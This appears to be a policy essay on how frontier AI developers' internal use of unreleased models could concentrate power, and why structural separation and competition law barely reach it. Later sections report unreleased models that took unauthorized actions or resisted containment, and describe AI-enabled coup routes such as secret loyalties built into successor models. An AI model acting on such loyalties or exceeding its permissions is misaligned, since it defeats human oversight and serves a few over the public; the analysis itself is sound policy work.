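# Internal deployment of frontier AI models as a route to concentrated power, and what structural separation leaves untouched

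## Internal deployment, structural separation and the question between them

Internal deployment means making an AI system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. Every frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) goes through a period of internal deployment, because its developer has it first and can use it, sometimes for months, before customers see it. Structural separation, an older idea from the regulation of railways and banks, forbids one company from owning or operating two linked kinds of business. Some legal scholars and think tanks and, since October 2026, a member of the US Congress want to apply it to AI, so that chips, cloud computing and AI models have different owners.

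People propose structural separation because they fear that AI will give a few companies too much power, and worries about internal deployment come from much the same fear. But separation hardly addresses internal deployment, because it acts on ownership and on dealings between businesses. A developer (a company that trains frontier models) can keep its best model in-house and use it to speed up its own research, plan strategy or gain influence, all without selling anything. It also doesn't need to own a chip maker or a data centre if it can rent the machines.

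### Who uses a model in private, and for what

The definition of internal deployment comes from *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. The report calls a system internally deployed when a company makes it available "exclusively for the developing organization". Under this definition, engineers' use of a chatbot their company also sells is not by itself internal deployment, because a rival can buy the chatbot too.

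But Stix and colleagues also define an "AI system" broadly, to include the prompts and databases around a model as well as its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. A company can therefore sell one version of a model and deploy another internally. Their example is the "helpful-only" model, which complies with every request, including harmful ones. Developers experiment with such models in research but do not offer them to the public.

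They then distinguish privileged access from privileged application, which are easily confused. Privileged access is about who may use the model before outsiders can. This could be the whole company, a few chosen teams, or a handful of people at the top, perhaps only the chief executive. Other AI systems may also be users, and conceivably the only ones. Privileged application is about what those users do with the model. Uses range from helping an employee with a query, to taking over part of someone's work, to running whole projects or replacing entire teams.

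Access to an internal model can be wide or narrow regardless of how serious its application is. Ten thousand employees might use a model to tidy up their emails, while five executives use one to plan how to outmanoeuvre a regulator. The executives' use is more serious, and fewer people are in a position to object to it. Stix and colleagues admit that much of their account is conjecture, since developers publish so little about what happens inside their companies, but the distinction between access and application doesn't depend on the missing facts.

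Research automation is the use of AI systems to do AI research and development. Researchers have used modest forms of it for years, such as algorithms that search through possible model designs or tune the settings of a training run. In the newer, more ambitious form, AI systems propose an idea, write the code to test it, run the experiment, and add whatever works to the company's codebase. If the result is a more capable system, that system can do the research in the next round.

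Stix and colleagues suggest that a company able to do this well might go from hundreds of AI researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, and that the income from selling access to the model could then seem small compared with the value of using it. It is very uncertain whether a company could do this well, but the possibility explains why one might prefer to keep a very good model to itself.

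### The AI stack

Investors and analysts often describe the AI industry as a stack, in which each layer depends on the ones beneath it. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides the stack into four layers. The bottom layer is hardware, especially the specialised processors that do the arithmetic. The second is cloud computing, in which the owners of data centres full of those processors rent them out. The third is the models, and the fourth is the applications that people use.

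The two law professors give the example of ChatGPT, an application that drew on OpenAI's model GPT-4. The model ran in Microsoft's Azure cloud, on chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured. The bottom two layers, the cloud and the chips, supply the upper two with compute, the processing power a developer needs to train and run a model.

The lower layers of the AI stack, hardware and cloud computing, are very concentrated. Equitable Growth's *The AI Technology Stack* (2025) lists Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines, among the few dominant hardware firms. Amazon took 31% of worldwide cloud revenue in the last quarter of 2024, Microsoft 24% and Google's parent Alphabet 11%, according to figures in Ramzanali's *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025).

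The layers also overlap. Google and Amazon build their own models, and all three cloud companies have invested in developers that rent from them. Open Markets Institute's *The Corner Newsletter* (2026) put Microsoft's share of OpenAI at 27% and Google's share of Anthropic at 14%, and reported that Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic thus rents computing from companies that also invest in it and compete with it. *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* (2025), from the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, traces these partnerships to the developers' need for compute, describing companies that cannot train their growing models without a cloud company's help.

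### What structural separation would do

A business that supplies its own competitors is tempted to charge them more than it charges itself, or to serve them last. Congress has dealt with this problem before. The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred railways from carrying the goods of companies in which they held a stake (with one exception), so that a railway would have no reason to favour its own coal over another mine's. After the crash of 1929, Congress separated commercial banking from investment banking.

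Regulators could instead let the company keep both businesses and require it to treat all customers alike. Narechania and Sitaraman think this is harder to enforce than separation. Someone has to audit prices and service quality, and the customers who could complain may be afraid to upset a supplier they depend on. With separation, an official only has to establish that the company is in a forbidden line of business.

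For AI, AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* gives four main versions:

- Cloud companies may not take part in the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products rest. Amazon could keep its cloud and its shop, but would have to give up its Nova models.
- Large technology companies must divest their clouds. Amazon could keep Nova, and Amazon Web Services would become a company of its own.
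- Chip designers may not invest in companies that develop AI. Nvidia is the obvious case.
- Companies that make foundation models may not enter other AI-related markets. This is close to what lawyers call a line-of-business restriction, a rule that bars a company from named activities or markets, whoever owns it.

The advocates don't all want to divide companies in the same place. Narechania and Sitaraman would separate the cloud from everything above it, but for now they would not force chips and cloud apart, because designing the two together may have engineering benefits. Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group, draws the line in nearly the same place and has written a sample bill. The bill would give cloud companies twelve months to leave the AI model, AI application and finished software businesses, except for AI they use only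 in their own operations. It would also bar anyone from working for, or sitting on the boards of, both halves of a divided company.

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat whose Seattle district includes Amazon's headquarters, proposed the most prominent political version, the National AI Charter Act, in October 2026. It is a framework and not yet a bill. It would let a company own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, and would prohibit cross-shareholdings and interlocking boards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026) reports that when an interviewer asked whether Amazon Web Services would have to divest either its cloud or its AI systems, Jayapal said it would.

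Jayapal's framework goes well beyond separation. It would keep AI companies out of search, social media, retail, banking and pharmaceuticals, and require federal approval before the release of high-risk systems. It does not define "AI company", so it is hard to tell exactly which firms would have to split.

### The harms its advocates have in mind

Most of the case for separation concerns what a cloud company can do to the businesses that rent from it. Ramzanali cites an example from an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition agency, in which a large cloud provider that was short of chips put a startup's needs behind those of a big AI partner. Narechania and Sitaraman add that cloud companies can copy their customers' products, as several firms have accused Amazon of doing, and that fees and technical obstacles make it expensive to move to another cloud. They expect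 investors to stop backing new companies if the owner of the infrastructure can take their good ideas. Jayapal similarly says she wants to keep chip and cloud companies from controlling the models that depend on them.

Concentration in AI raises wider worries too. If hospitals, banks and the armed forces all depend on a few providers, one cyberattack or bad storm can disrupt many of them at once. Profits may go mostly to a small number of executives and shareholders. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that concentration also endangers democracy, because a few models could come to shape what people read and discuss, and because rich companies and individuals get their way in politics more often than others do. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* more bluntly targets the power of Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta.

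These writers care about more than prices. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, gave six justifications for structural separation in a 2019 article. One was to prevent excessive concentrations of power, and Ramzanali thinks all six apply to the cloud.

Still, the power they describe nearly always comes from a position in a market. A company has it because others must buy from it, because it has grown rich by selling to them, or because the public gets its information through its products. Most of this work treats the independent developer as a customer who needs protection from its supplier, whereas people who worry about internal deployment see the developer itself as the danger, because of the models it keeps for its own use.

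Most advocates of separation did not design it for that problem, so failing to solve it is not a flaw in their proposal as competition policy. Similarly, the five recommendations from Stix and colleagues cover matters such as testing, access rules and disclosure to governments, but none addresses the ownership of chips or clouds. Trouble would arise only if legislators mistook separation for a general cure for concentrated power in AI.

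### Decisive advantage, and what remains after separation

At the extreme, private use of a model could give a company a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to prevail over the rivals and institutions that oppose it. The phrase goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses a "decisive strategic advantage", a superiority in technology and other resources great enough to dominate the whole world. The sense here is less extreme, since a company that could reliably defeat its competitors, its regulators and the courts of its own country would have a decisive advantage even if it had no prospect of ruling any other country.

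A decisive advantage requires much more power than market dominance. Google handles about 90% of web searches, according to Ramzanali, but a judge can still order it to change how it does business. A company with a decisive advantage could ignore such an order or prevent a judge from issuing it.

Stix and colleagues fear that rapid progress behind closed doors could let power build up without anyone outside noticing, until it disrupts democratic institutions. They do not claim that any company is close to this. They cite a comparison with wartime codebreaking, where a capability that only a few people knew about changed the outcome. The comparison is apt in at least one respect, since a codebreaker's advantage lasts only as long as the other side doesn't know about it, so nobody would have thought of selling it.

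Suppose separation succeeds completely, in a stronger form than some of its advocates want. Chips, clouds and models all have different owners. No cloud company or chip designer owns stock in a developer or has a director in common with one, and every developer rents compute on the same terms. One of these developers trains a model better than anything on the market and decides not to release it. What could that company, which owns only models, still do with them in private, and could that lead to anything like a decisive advantage?

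A company that keeps its best model for internal use may not be able to do whatever it likes with it. Automating research takes a lot of compute, and in this scenario someone else owns all of it. The company has to pay for that compute without revenue from selling its best product, and its competitors may be only a few months behind.

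## What separation rules act on, and why private use escapes them

Marlow is a hypothetical developer in this fully separated industry. It owns only models and rents its compute, so it already complies with every proposal to split the stack. Going through its work one act at a time makes it easier to see where separation rules apply and where they don't.

1. Marlow rents compute. Separation changes this act more than any other, because a cloud company with no models of its own has no reason to serve Marlow last. The neutrality rule in Ramzanali's sample bill would go further and ban volume discounts, as well as favours to affiliated customers when chips are scarce. But these rules cover the terms of the rental and not what Marlow does with the machines. Narechania and Sitaraman compare the separated cloud to electricity, a commodity open to all kinds of uses, and private use is one of them.
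2. It trains a model. No separation rule applies. Training models is Marlow's permitted business, and much of the point of separation is to give companies like Marlow a fair chance at it.
3. It tests the model. Again no separation rule applies, whether Marlow tests for a week or a year. Some laws do require testing or disclosure, but they don't depend on who owns the data centre.
4. It uses the model in its own research. There is no buyer, no price and no supplier to favour, and the model never leaves the layer in which Marlow built it. Running it takes more compute, which Marlow rents on the same terms as before.
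5. It uses the model for planning, perhaps to predict a rival's next release or to draft a lobbying campaign. A ban on shared directors would keep the cloud company's people off Marlow's board, which if anything leaves fewer outsiders in a position to object.
6. It sells access. Here the rules apply again. A cloud company that resells Marlow's model has to treat it like any other, and a line-of-business restriction could limit which markets Marlow enters.

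The rules therefore apply when Marlow buys or sells. If it decides not to sell its best model, the rules can regulate only its renting of compute.

The wording of an actual proposal bears this out. The exemption in Ramzanali's sample bill covers models that a cloud company uses "solely to improve operations" and does not offer to customers. This is sensible enough, since anyone running a data centre will want AI to find faults and keep out hackers. But the exemption sets no limit on how capable the model may be. A cloud company could train a frontier model, use it to redesign its data centres, and break the law only on the day it sold access. (Whether a plan to outmanoeuvre a regulator counts as improving operations would be a question for a court.)

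The bill also leaves out private clouds, which are computing that a company owns and uses itself. Ramzanali explains that companies of all sizes still run their own machines, and accepts that a company like Meta could therefore keep building data centres for its own models. A developer with enough money could own both the machines and the models, as long as it didn't rent out any of the machines. Representative Jayapal's framework would presumably forbid this joint ownership, but it would not stop Marlow from using its unreleased model.

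### How far OpenAI and Anthropic already resemble Marlow

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, belongs to Alphabet, which owns both a cloud and a chip design business. The other two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, are already separate in the most basic sense, since neither is a subsidiary of a chip or cloud company, but they are less separate financially.

The best evidence concerns Anthropic, which first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the month before, sets out an unusual division of votes. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. A trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, chooses a majority of the board. The strategic partners mostly hold non-voting stock.

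Two of those partners own large stakes in Anthropic. After the share sale, Amazon held 14.6% and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*. Amazon also holds notes that it can convert into shares under certain conditions, which would raise its stake to 23.6% if it converted them all. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC together bought another $26 billion of shares at the offering price.

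In return, Lichtenberg reports, Anthropic must pay Google a minimum of about $121.3 billion by July 2033 and Amazon a minimum of $110 billion by April 2036, whether or not it uses the compute. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that its compute commitments to all suppliers came to $895.4 billion. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash for leased chips, normally at 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt each quarter.

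The cloud companies also sell Anthropic's products through their marketplaces, which accounted for about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. In the prospectus, Anthropic says Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It warns that they may put their own compute needs first, and may learn things about its operations that help their competing models. Advocates of separation describe almost exactly these conflicts.

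OpenAI's ownership is harder to establish. A restructuring left its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the business, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) gives the Foundation 26% and Microsoft 27%, but those are the stakes they received in October 2025, and OpenAI has sold many shares since. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced investments of $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from Nvidia and $30 billion from the Japanese investment group SoftBank, valuing the company at $730 billion before the new money. These investments would reduce Microsoft's 27% to between 23% and 24% unless it bought more shares.

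Amazon held roughly 5% of OpenAI by July 2026, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Insider Monkey in *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. SoftBank, which controls the chip designer Arm, held about 13% by November, according to *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026) on the Chinese business news site 每经网.

Ramzanali's bill treats owning 25% of a company's stock as control. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI may now be above or below that threshold, and Amazon's stake in Anthropic would stay below it even after full conversion. But the bill also forbids a "beneficial interest", which it defines as access to competitively sensitive information or the ability to affect strategic decisions. Amazon and Google might well have such an interest in Anthropic, judging by the warnings in its prospectus.

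Anthropic and OpenAI are both trying to own more of what they use. Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it was assembling a team to design its own chips, according to The Standard's *Anthropic to build in house chip design team for Claude hire engineers*. NDTV reported in April 2026 that OpenAI was also pursuing its own chips and that an advanced design costs about half a billion dollars. It also reported that Anthropic had committed $50 billion to American computing infrastructure. Ramzanali's *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* describes OpenAI as buying part of AMD, a competitor of Nvidia.

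Anthropic is also testing how much its own models can help with the chip work, according to The Information's *Anthropic Touts Claude's Chip Design Skills to IPO Investors*. So a developer's internal use of its models can help it enter a layer that a separation rule might later require it to leave. A rule against owning infrastructure might stop Anthropic from keeping a chip business, but it would not stop the company from using its models to become good at designing chips.

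OpenAI and Anthropic resemble Marlow in who controls them but differ from it in who finances and supplies them. Separation would remove that difference by making the suppliers sell their shares and deal with the developers as ordinary customers. The developers would keep their unreleased models. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, suspects that the big technology companies avoid controlling stakes only because those would draw scrutiny. If so, separation would remove some real influence that the suppliers have over the developers, and the people who hold the votes at OpenAI and Anthropic would be less constrained than they are now.

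Google would change much more. As Ramzanali points out, it designs its own AI chips, rents them out through its cloud, trains Gemini on them, and puts Gemini into Search, Maps and its advertising business. After a full separation, Google DeepMind would have to rent chips from a company under different ownership. This could make it noticeably weaker, but it would also make it a developer much like Anthropic, whose plans for its own models already worry people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as making the use of AI to improve AI the core of Anthropic's business plan, and as warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

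### Why competition law has little hold on an unsold model

Ordinary competition law may not reach a model that its owner keeps for private use. In the United States, section 2 of the Sherman Act applies to a company that has monopoly power in a market, or a dangerous probability of getting it, and that uses improper means to gain or keep it. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. Courts usually begin by looking at shares of sales, and a model that nobody can buy has no sales to add to its owner's share. Marlow could have the best model in the world and still be only the fifth-largest AI company by sales.

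Courts sometimes count what a company makes for its own use. In the *Alcoa* case of 1945, Judge Learned Hand counted the aluminium ingot that Alcoa turned into its own products as well as the ingot it sold, which helped bring its market share above 90%. But Alcoa's ingot was a standard commodity with a price, and Alcoa's own use of it affected the market for the rest. Doing the same with an internal model would be novel, though perhaps possible. An authority would have to decide which market the model's research work belonged to and how to measure that work.

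Even if a court found Marlow dominant, Marlow's rivals would have to show that keeping the model to itself was unlawful. Their best American precedent would be *Aspen Skiing* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and a smaller company, Highlands, owned the fourth. For years they had sold a joint ticket for all four. The larger company ended the arrangement and then refused to sell Highlands its lift tickets even at the full retail price, so Highlands could not put together its own package. The Supreme Court upheld a jury's verdict against the larger company, which had turned away profitable sales with no good business reason, apparently to hurt its rival.

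In *Trinko* (2004) the Court described *Aspen Skiing* as at or near the outer boundary of antitrust liability. A federal statute required the telephone company Verizon to let rivals use parts of its network, and a rival's customer complained that Verizon had deliberately filled the rivals' orders late. The Court found no antitrust violation. Verizon had never chosen to deal with these rivals, so it had no voluntary arrangement to abandon. The services in question were internal to the company and not sold to the public, and rivals had access to them only because of the statute. The Court also worried that forced sharing would discourage investment, leave judges to set prices, and make collusion easier.

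An internal model is much more like the inside of Verizon's network than like a lift ticket, because nobody outside has bought it and it has no retail price. Rivals would have a better case if a developer had sold them its best models for years and then stopped, at a cost to itself, to weaken them. Even then, the developer could say it was short of compute or thought the new model unsafe to release, and either explanation might be true.

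The European test comes from *Bronner* (1998). An Austrian publisher, whose newspaper had less than 4% of the country's daily circulation, wanted to use a much larger competitor's home-delivery network. The Court of Justice ruled that refusing access is abusive only if the refusal is likely to eliminate all competition from the company requesting access, has no objective justification, and concerns something indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute. The publisher had substitutes, since it could send its papers by post or sell them in kiosks. It also could not rely on its own circulation being too small to pay for a second network. It would have had to show that a second network made no economic sense even for a newspaper business as large as its competitor's.

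A rival whose model is only slightly worse than Marlow's would struggle to argue that Marlow's model is indispensable. The argument would become more plausible if Marlow's lead grew too large for any rival to catch up.

*Android Auto* (case C-233/23, 2025) relaxed the European test for some assets. Android Auto is Google's system for showing phone apps on a car's dashboard. Enel X, part of an Italian energy group, had an app for finding and booking electric-car chargers, and Google declined to make the app work with the system. Italy's competition authority fined Google about €102 million. One question before the Court of Justice was whether Android Auto had to be indispensable to Enel X for the refusal to be abusive.

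The Court held that it did not. *Bronner*'s strict conditions apply to an asset that a dominant company has developed solely for its own business, because a duty to share it would interfere with the company's freedom of contract and might discourage it from investing. If the company developed a platform with a view to letting other businesses use it, those conditions don't apply, and refusing access can be abusive even though the excluded app can survive without the platform, provided that access would make the app more attractive to consumers. The company may still refuse if access would threaten the platform's security or is technically impossible. If the only obstacle is that the necessary software doesn't exist yet, the company must develop it within a reasonable time, and may ask for appropriate payment.

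The judgment is about a car dashboard, so its application to AI models has to be inferred. A model that a developer trains solely for its own researchers seems to fall under *Bronner*, and a model it already sells through an interface open to other businesses seems to fall under *Android Auto*. The difficult case is a model the developer means to sell eventually but uses alone for six months first. A rival could argue that the developer built the model with outside users in mind, and that it belongs to an open platform, the sales interface. The developer could reply that no outsider has had access to this model, and that a company may change its mind about a product before launch.

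The developer's reply seems somewhat stronger while the model is used only internally, though both arguments have some merit. If courts accepted the developer's reply, a developer that never intended to sell would be the most certain to avoid a duty to share.

### Restricting the developer's other business

Perhaps the law should keep the developer itself out of other markets, as one of the AI Now Institute's versions of separation would. Senator Bernie Sanders has published a much more detailed proposal of this kind, a draft U.S. Senate bill called the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. It would give companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI 90 days to leave every other kind of business. They could not finance or own a company outside AI, be owned by one, share a director with one, or join it in a joint venture.

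The bill's definition of AI business includes data centres, AI chips, advanced robotics, and the development or sale of any model trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The bill would separate AI from the rest of the economy but still let one company own the whole AI stack. Google could keep its chips, cloud and models together if it separated them from Search. Amazon would have to give up either its Anthropic shares or its retail business.

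The restriction would stop Marlow from starting a hedge fund or buying a drug company, which are some of the ways it could turn a private lead into money or into control of other industries. But the bill permits AI business, which includes using a model to build the next one or to plan against another developer. Lobbying is not a separate line of business, so the restriction would not cover it either. A law that covered these activities would have to prohibit particular uses, as bank regulation does with some kinds of trading on a bank's own account.

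The Senate bill counts developing a model as AI business even if the developer sells nothing. But its threshold depends on receipts, and a rich newcomer that lived on its investors' money and never sold access would have none. The tax is the part of the bill most likely to affect private use. It would give a public fund half of each company's shares and the right to put representatives on the board.

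It is also unclear whether a line-of-business restriction would make developers more or less likely to release their models. A developer that cannot enter pharmaceuticals has more reason to sell its model to companies that can, which would give outsiders use of it. But the restriction also leaves the developer with fewer profitable internal uses for the model, and the main one remaining is more AI research.

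### When a private lead reaches a market

Defenders of competition policy can fairly reply that a company gains only so much from a private lead until it uses it, and that many of the worthwhile uses are in markets. If Marlow used its lead to buy a rival or a chip designer, competition authorities could try to block the deal before it closed. They can consider the deal's likely effects, so Marlow's small share of current sales would not by itself rule out a challenge. The AI Now Institute wants closer scrutiny of mergers and partnerships, though mainly those involving the largest cloud companies.

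Courts can also order a company to share what it has built once they find that it has broken the law, and they have more freedom to do so than the cases on refusal to supply suggest. In September 2025 a federal judge ordered Google to give qualified competitors parts of its search index and data on how people use its search engine. Google had built the index and collected the data for its own business. The order was a remedy for an unlawful monopoly, so the judge did not have to find that Google had a general duty to share them. A developer that used its private lead to win a market, and then protected its position with exclusive contracts, could face the same kind of order, perhaps one that covered its internal models.

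So the reply has some force, but only where there is an acquisition or an offence. Marlow could grow without anyone's approval by hiring people and improving its models. If it then launched a product so much better than its rivals' that it took most of the market, this would not in itself be illegal, since both American and European law allow a company to become dominant by being better. If Marlow used its lead only for political influence, that lead might never appear in any market.

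Competition cases are also slow. The Justice Department sued Google over search in October 2020. In August 2024 the court ruled that Google had broken the law, and thirteen months later it ordered Google to share data. Merger review is faster, but the authorities would have nothing to review until Marlow chose to make an acquisition, and it could spend as long as it liked improving its models first.

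## How the most capable models stay inside, and who can use them

A company often keeps its best model to itself just because it hasn't finished testing it. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reports that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spent months inside their companies before the public could use them, while staff evaluated and refined them. If tests show that a model is very good at breaking into computers, its developer has a reason to delay release further, until it can block dangerous requests.

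Companies also have commercial reasons to keep their most capable models internal. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and asked whether companies would release models that could contribute meaningfully to frontier AI research. In twelve of the interviews, the researchers brought up competitive advantage, since selling such a model would help rivals catch up.

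Scarce compute came up in ten interviews. A company has a limited number of chips, and those serving customers can't be used for experiments at the same time. One interviewee suggested that $100,000 of compute might be worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. If that is roughly right, customers would have to pay a lot to outbid the company's own research teams.

The danger that a capability would spread came up in six interviews. Anyone who can query a model can collect its answers and train a cheaper model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. One interviewee expected companies to do this to their own best models, keeping the large original and selling the smaller copies.

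The interviewees also had good reasons to expect companies to release their models. Financial pressure came up in ten interviews, and a startup founder pointed out that the labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and must show investors growing revenue. In seven, the researcher thought a government might step in, and one of them imagined an FBI raid. Some believed that AI companies know too little about other fields to make the best use of a model themselves, and would do better to sell it to people who know those fields. A few doubted that any company could keep its lead for long, because staff change jobs, spies steal secrets and other researchers make the same discoveries.

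The revenue argument is probably the best of these, but it only shows that a company must sell something. If a weaker version sells well, the company can keep the stronger one for internal use.

Field and colleagues report in their abstract that 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research models for internal use. The majority is less clear in the body of the paper. Of the 20 people who answered the question plainly, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers. Part of the difference may arise because the abstract's figure covers governments as well as companies.

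It is also hard to tell what the researchers feared most. The abstract lists concentrated power and faster progress out of public view as the most frequent concerns. Yet the paper tags only six interviews with power concentration, compared with 18 in which the researcher feared that automated research would amplify every other risk from AI, and 17 in which the researcher feared that society would adapt too slowly. Twenty of the 25 researchers did count the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks.

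The authors invited 182 people to recruit these 25 interviewees, ten of whom they found through professional contacts and recommendations. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier companies, and four others had done so before. One author devised the categories alone, and Anthropic's Claude sorted the interviewees' positions on the main questions. The study is therefore better evidence of why companies might withhold models than of how many researchers expect them to.

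### The evidence for a release gap

The release gap is the difference, in capability or in months, between a developer's best internal model and the best model outsiders can use. More than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that the companies have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that these models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement. Employees who are worried about a model may also be more willing to talk to a reporter than those who aren't.

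The mathematical results are better evidence, because anyone with the training can check a proof. Mills recounts that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased "research" version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, open for more than 150 years, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs.

A proof also depends on compute, however. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, describes how OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI ran around 10,000 coordinated AI agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own) for 88 hours. Few customers could afford that much compute, even if they had the same model. So results like these show what a developer can do in private, but not how much of it is due to a better model. This may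 not matter much to someone worried about concentrated power, since the developer has both the model and the compute.

Nobody has published a good estimate of the gap in months. AI Frontiers says only that models spend "months" inside. There are two cases with dates:

- OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further work before it released GPT-4 in 2023.
- In April 2026 Anthropic, citing a leap in hacking ability, restricted its new Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their software. The programme was called Project Glasswing. On 9 June, The Next Web reports, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block high-risk requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

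The second interval is about two months, but Anthropic had the model before April, and the gap did not close in June for the blocked uses. The gap was shorter for the organisations in Project Glasswing, which had access two months before other outsiders.

From these cases, two to six months is a reasonable guess for how long developers hold a given model before release. The gap between the best internal and best public models could be larger, because a developer may have something better inside by the time it releases a model. Developers' reports won't settle this because, as Pistillo and colleagues point out, they cover individual models at public release. Companies also have reasons to mislead. Some of the sceptics whom Field and colleagues interviewed noted that companies seeking investment gain by exaggerating what they have, while a company hoping to surprise its rivals would rather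 say little.

### Holding back release while internal use continues

By September 2026, both companies were releasing models to select partners first and slowing some releases, though neither was stopping, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace with development.

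If a developer stops releasing models but keeps improving them, the release gap grows by a month every month, and the faster the models improve, the further behind outsiders fall. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that capabilities are doubling roughly every four months, measured by the length of the tasks AI can complete. At that rate, a developer with a two-month gap has an internal model that can complete tasks about 1.4 times as long as its public model can. After a six-month pause, the gap is eight months and the internal model can complete tasks four times as long. At the slower rate that AI Frontiers gave in 2025, a doubling every seven months, the tasks would be only about 2.2 times as long after the same pause.

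This arithmetic assumes that the developer's own research continues at full speed, but Anthropic has slowed some of it. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), the company is delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and no specific incident prompted the decision.

But other research goes on during the delay. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The group expects a larger effect from rules that make a developer wait before using a new model in its own research, which Anthropic is trying out for 14 days at a time.

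Laws could have the same lopsided effect. Representative Jayapal's framework would require federal approval before the release of high-risk systems. Unless the eventual bill also covered internal use, a developer that failed to get approval could keep using the system internally, while its competitors and customers would have nothing comparable.

The companies reply that holding models back protects the public. Anthropic's chief executive, explaining the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), argues that people are less likely to lose control of a model if its developers will withhold it at signs of trouble, whether by choice or because someone makes them. Holding a model back can also prevent misuse. Criminals and the people defending against them can both use a model on general sale, but a restricted release like that of Mythos Preview gives the defenders a head start.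 Someone who worries about concentrated power can still support keeping some dangerous models off the market.

But people inside the company can still misuse a model that isn't on sale, and the model can misbehave while they are using it. Anthropic accepts at least part of this. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," a spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company is responsible for its own use of models. Unreleased models were behind some of the industry's most alarming incidents, including the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

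It is also hard for outsiders to tell why a company is withholding a model. A developer that does so purely to protect the public gets the same head start as one that wants to beat its rivals. Mills reports that employees and researchers are now debating whether future frontier models should stay internal permanently, and that one option is for companies to sell products in fields such as science and mathematics while keeping their best models internal. If that happened, many of the researchers interviewed in 2025 would have been right about the outcome, even if safety mattered more to the companies than most interviewees expected.

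### Three ways AI could concentrate command

If the best models stay inside, it matters who gives the orders there. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, starts from the observation that even dictators now depend on other people. Soldiers have to fight, officials have to carry out policy, and workers have to turn up, so all of them have some power to refuse. The authors describe three ways in which very advanced AI could remove that limit:

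- **AI loyal to leaders.** AI systems that replace staff may simply obey whoever runs the institution. In the authors' example, a developer builds AI engineers to follow any legal instruction, after managers argue that further ethical limits would hurt productivity. Those systems would then follow harmful orders that happened to be legal, perhaps including an order to tamper with the next generation of models.
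- **Secret loyalties.** A system appears to serve the law and the public while covertly advancing one person's interests. A chief executive with an obedient AI workforce could have it build such a loyalty into the next models, which would build it into their successors, and so on until an army or a government was using them.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people control abilities in strategy, persuasion, weapons design or hacking that nobody else can match. An executive could demand this access on grounds of security or productivity.

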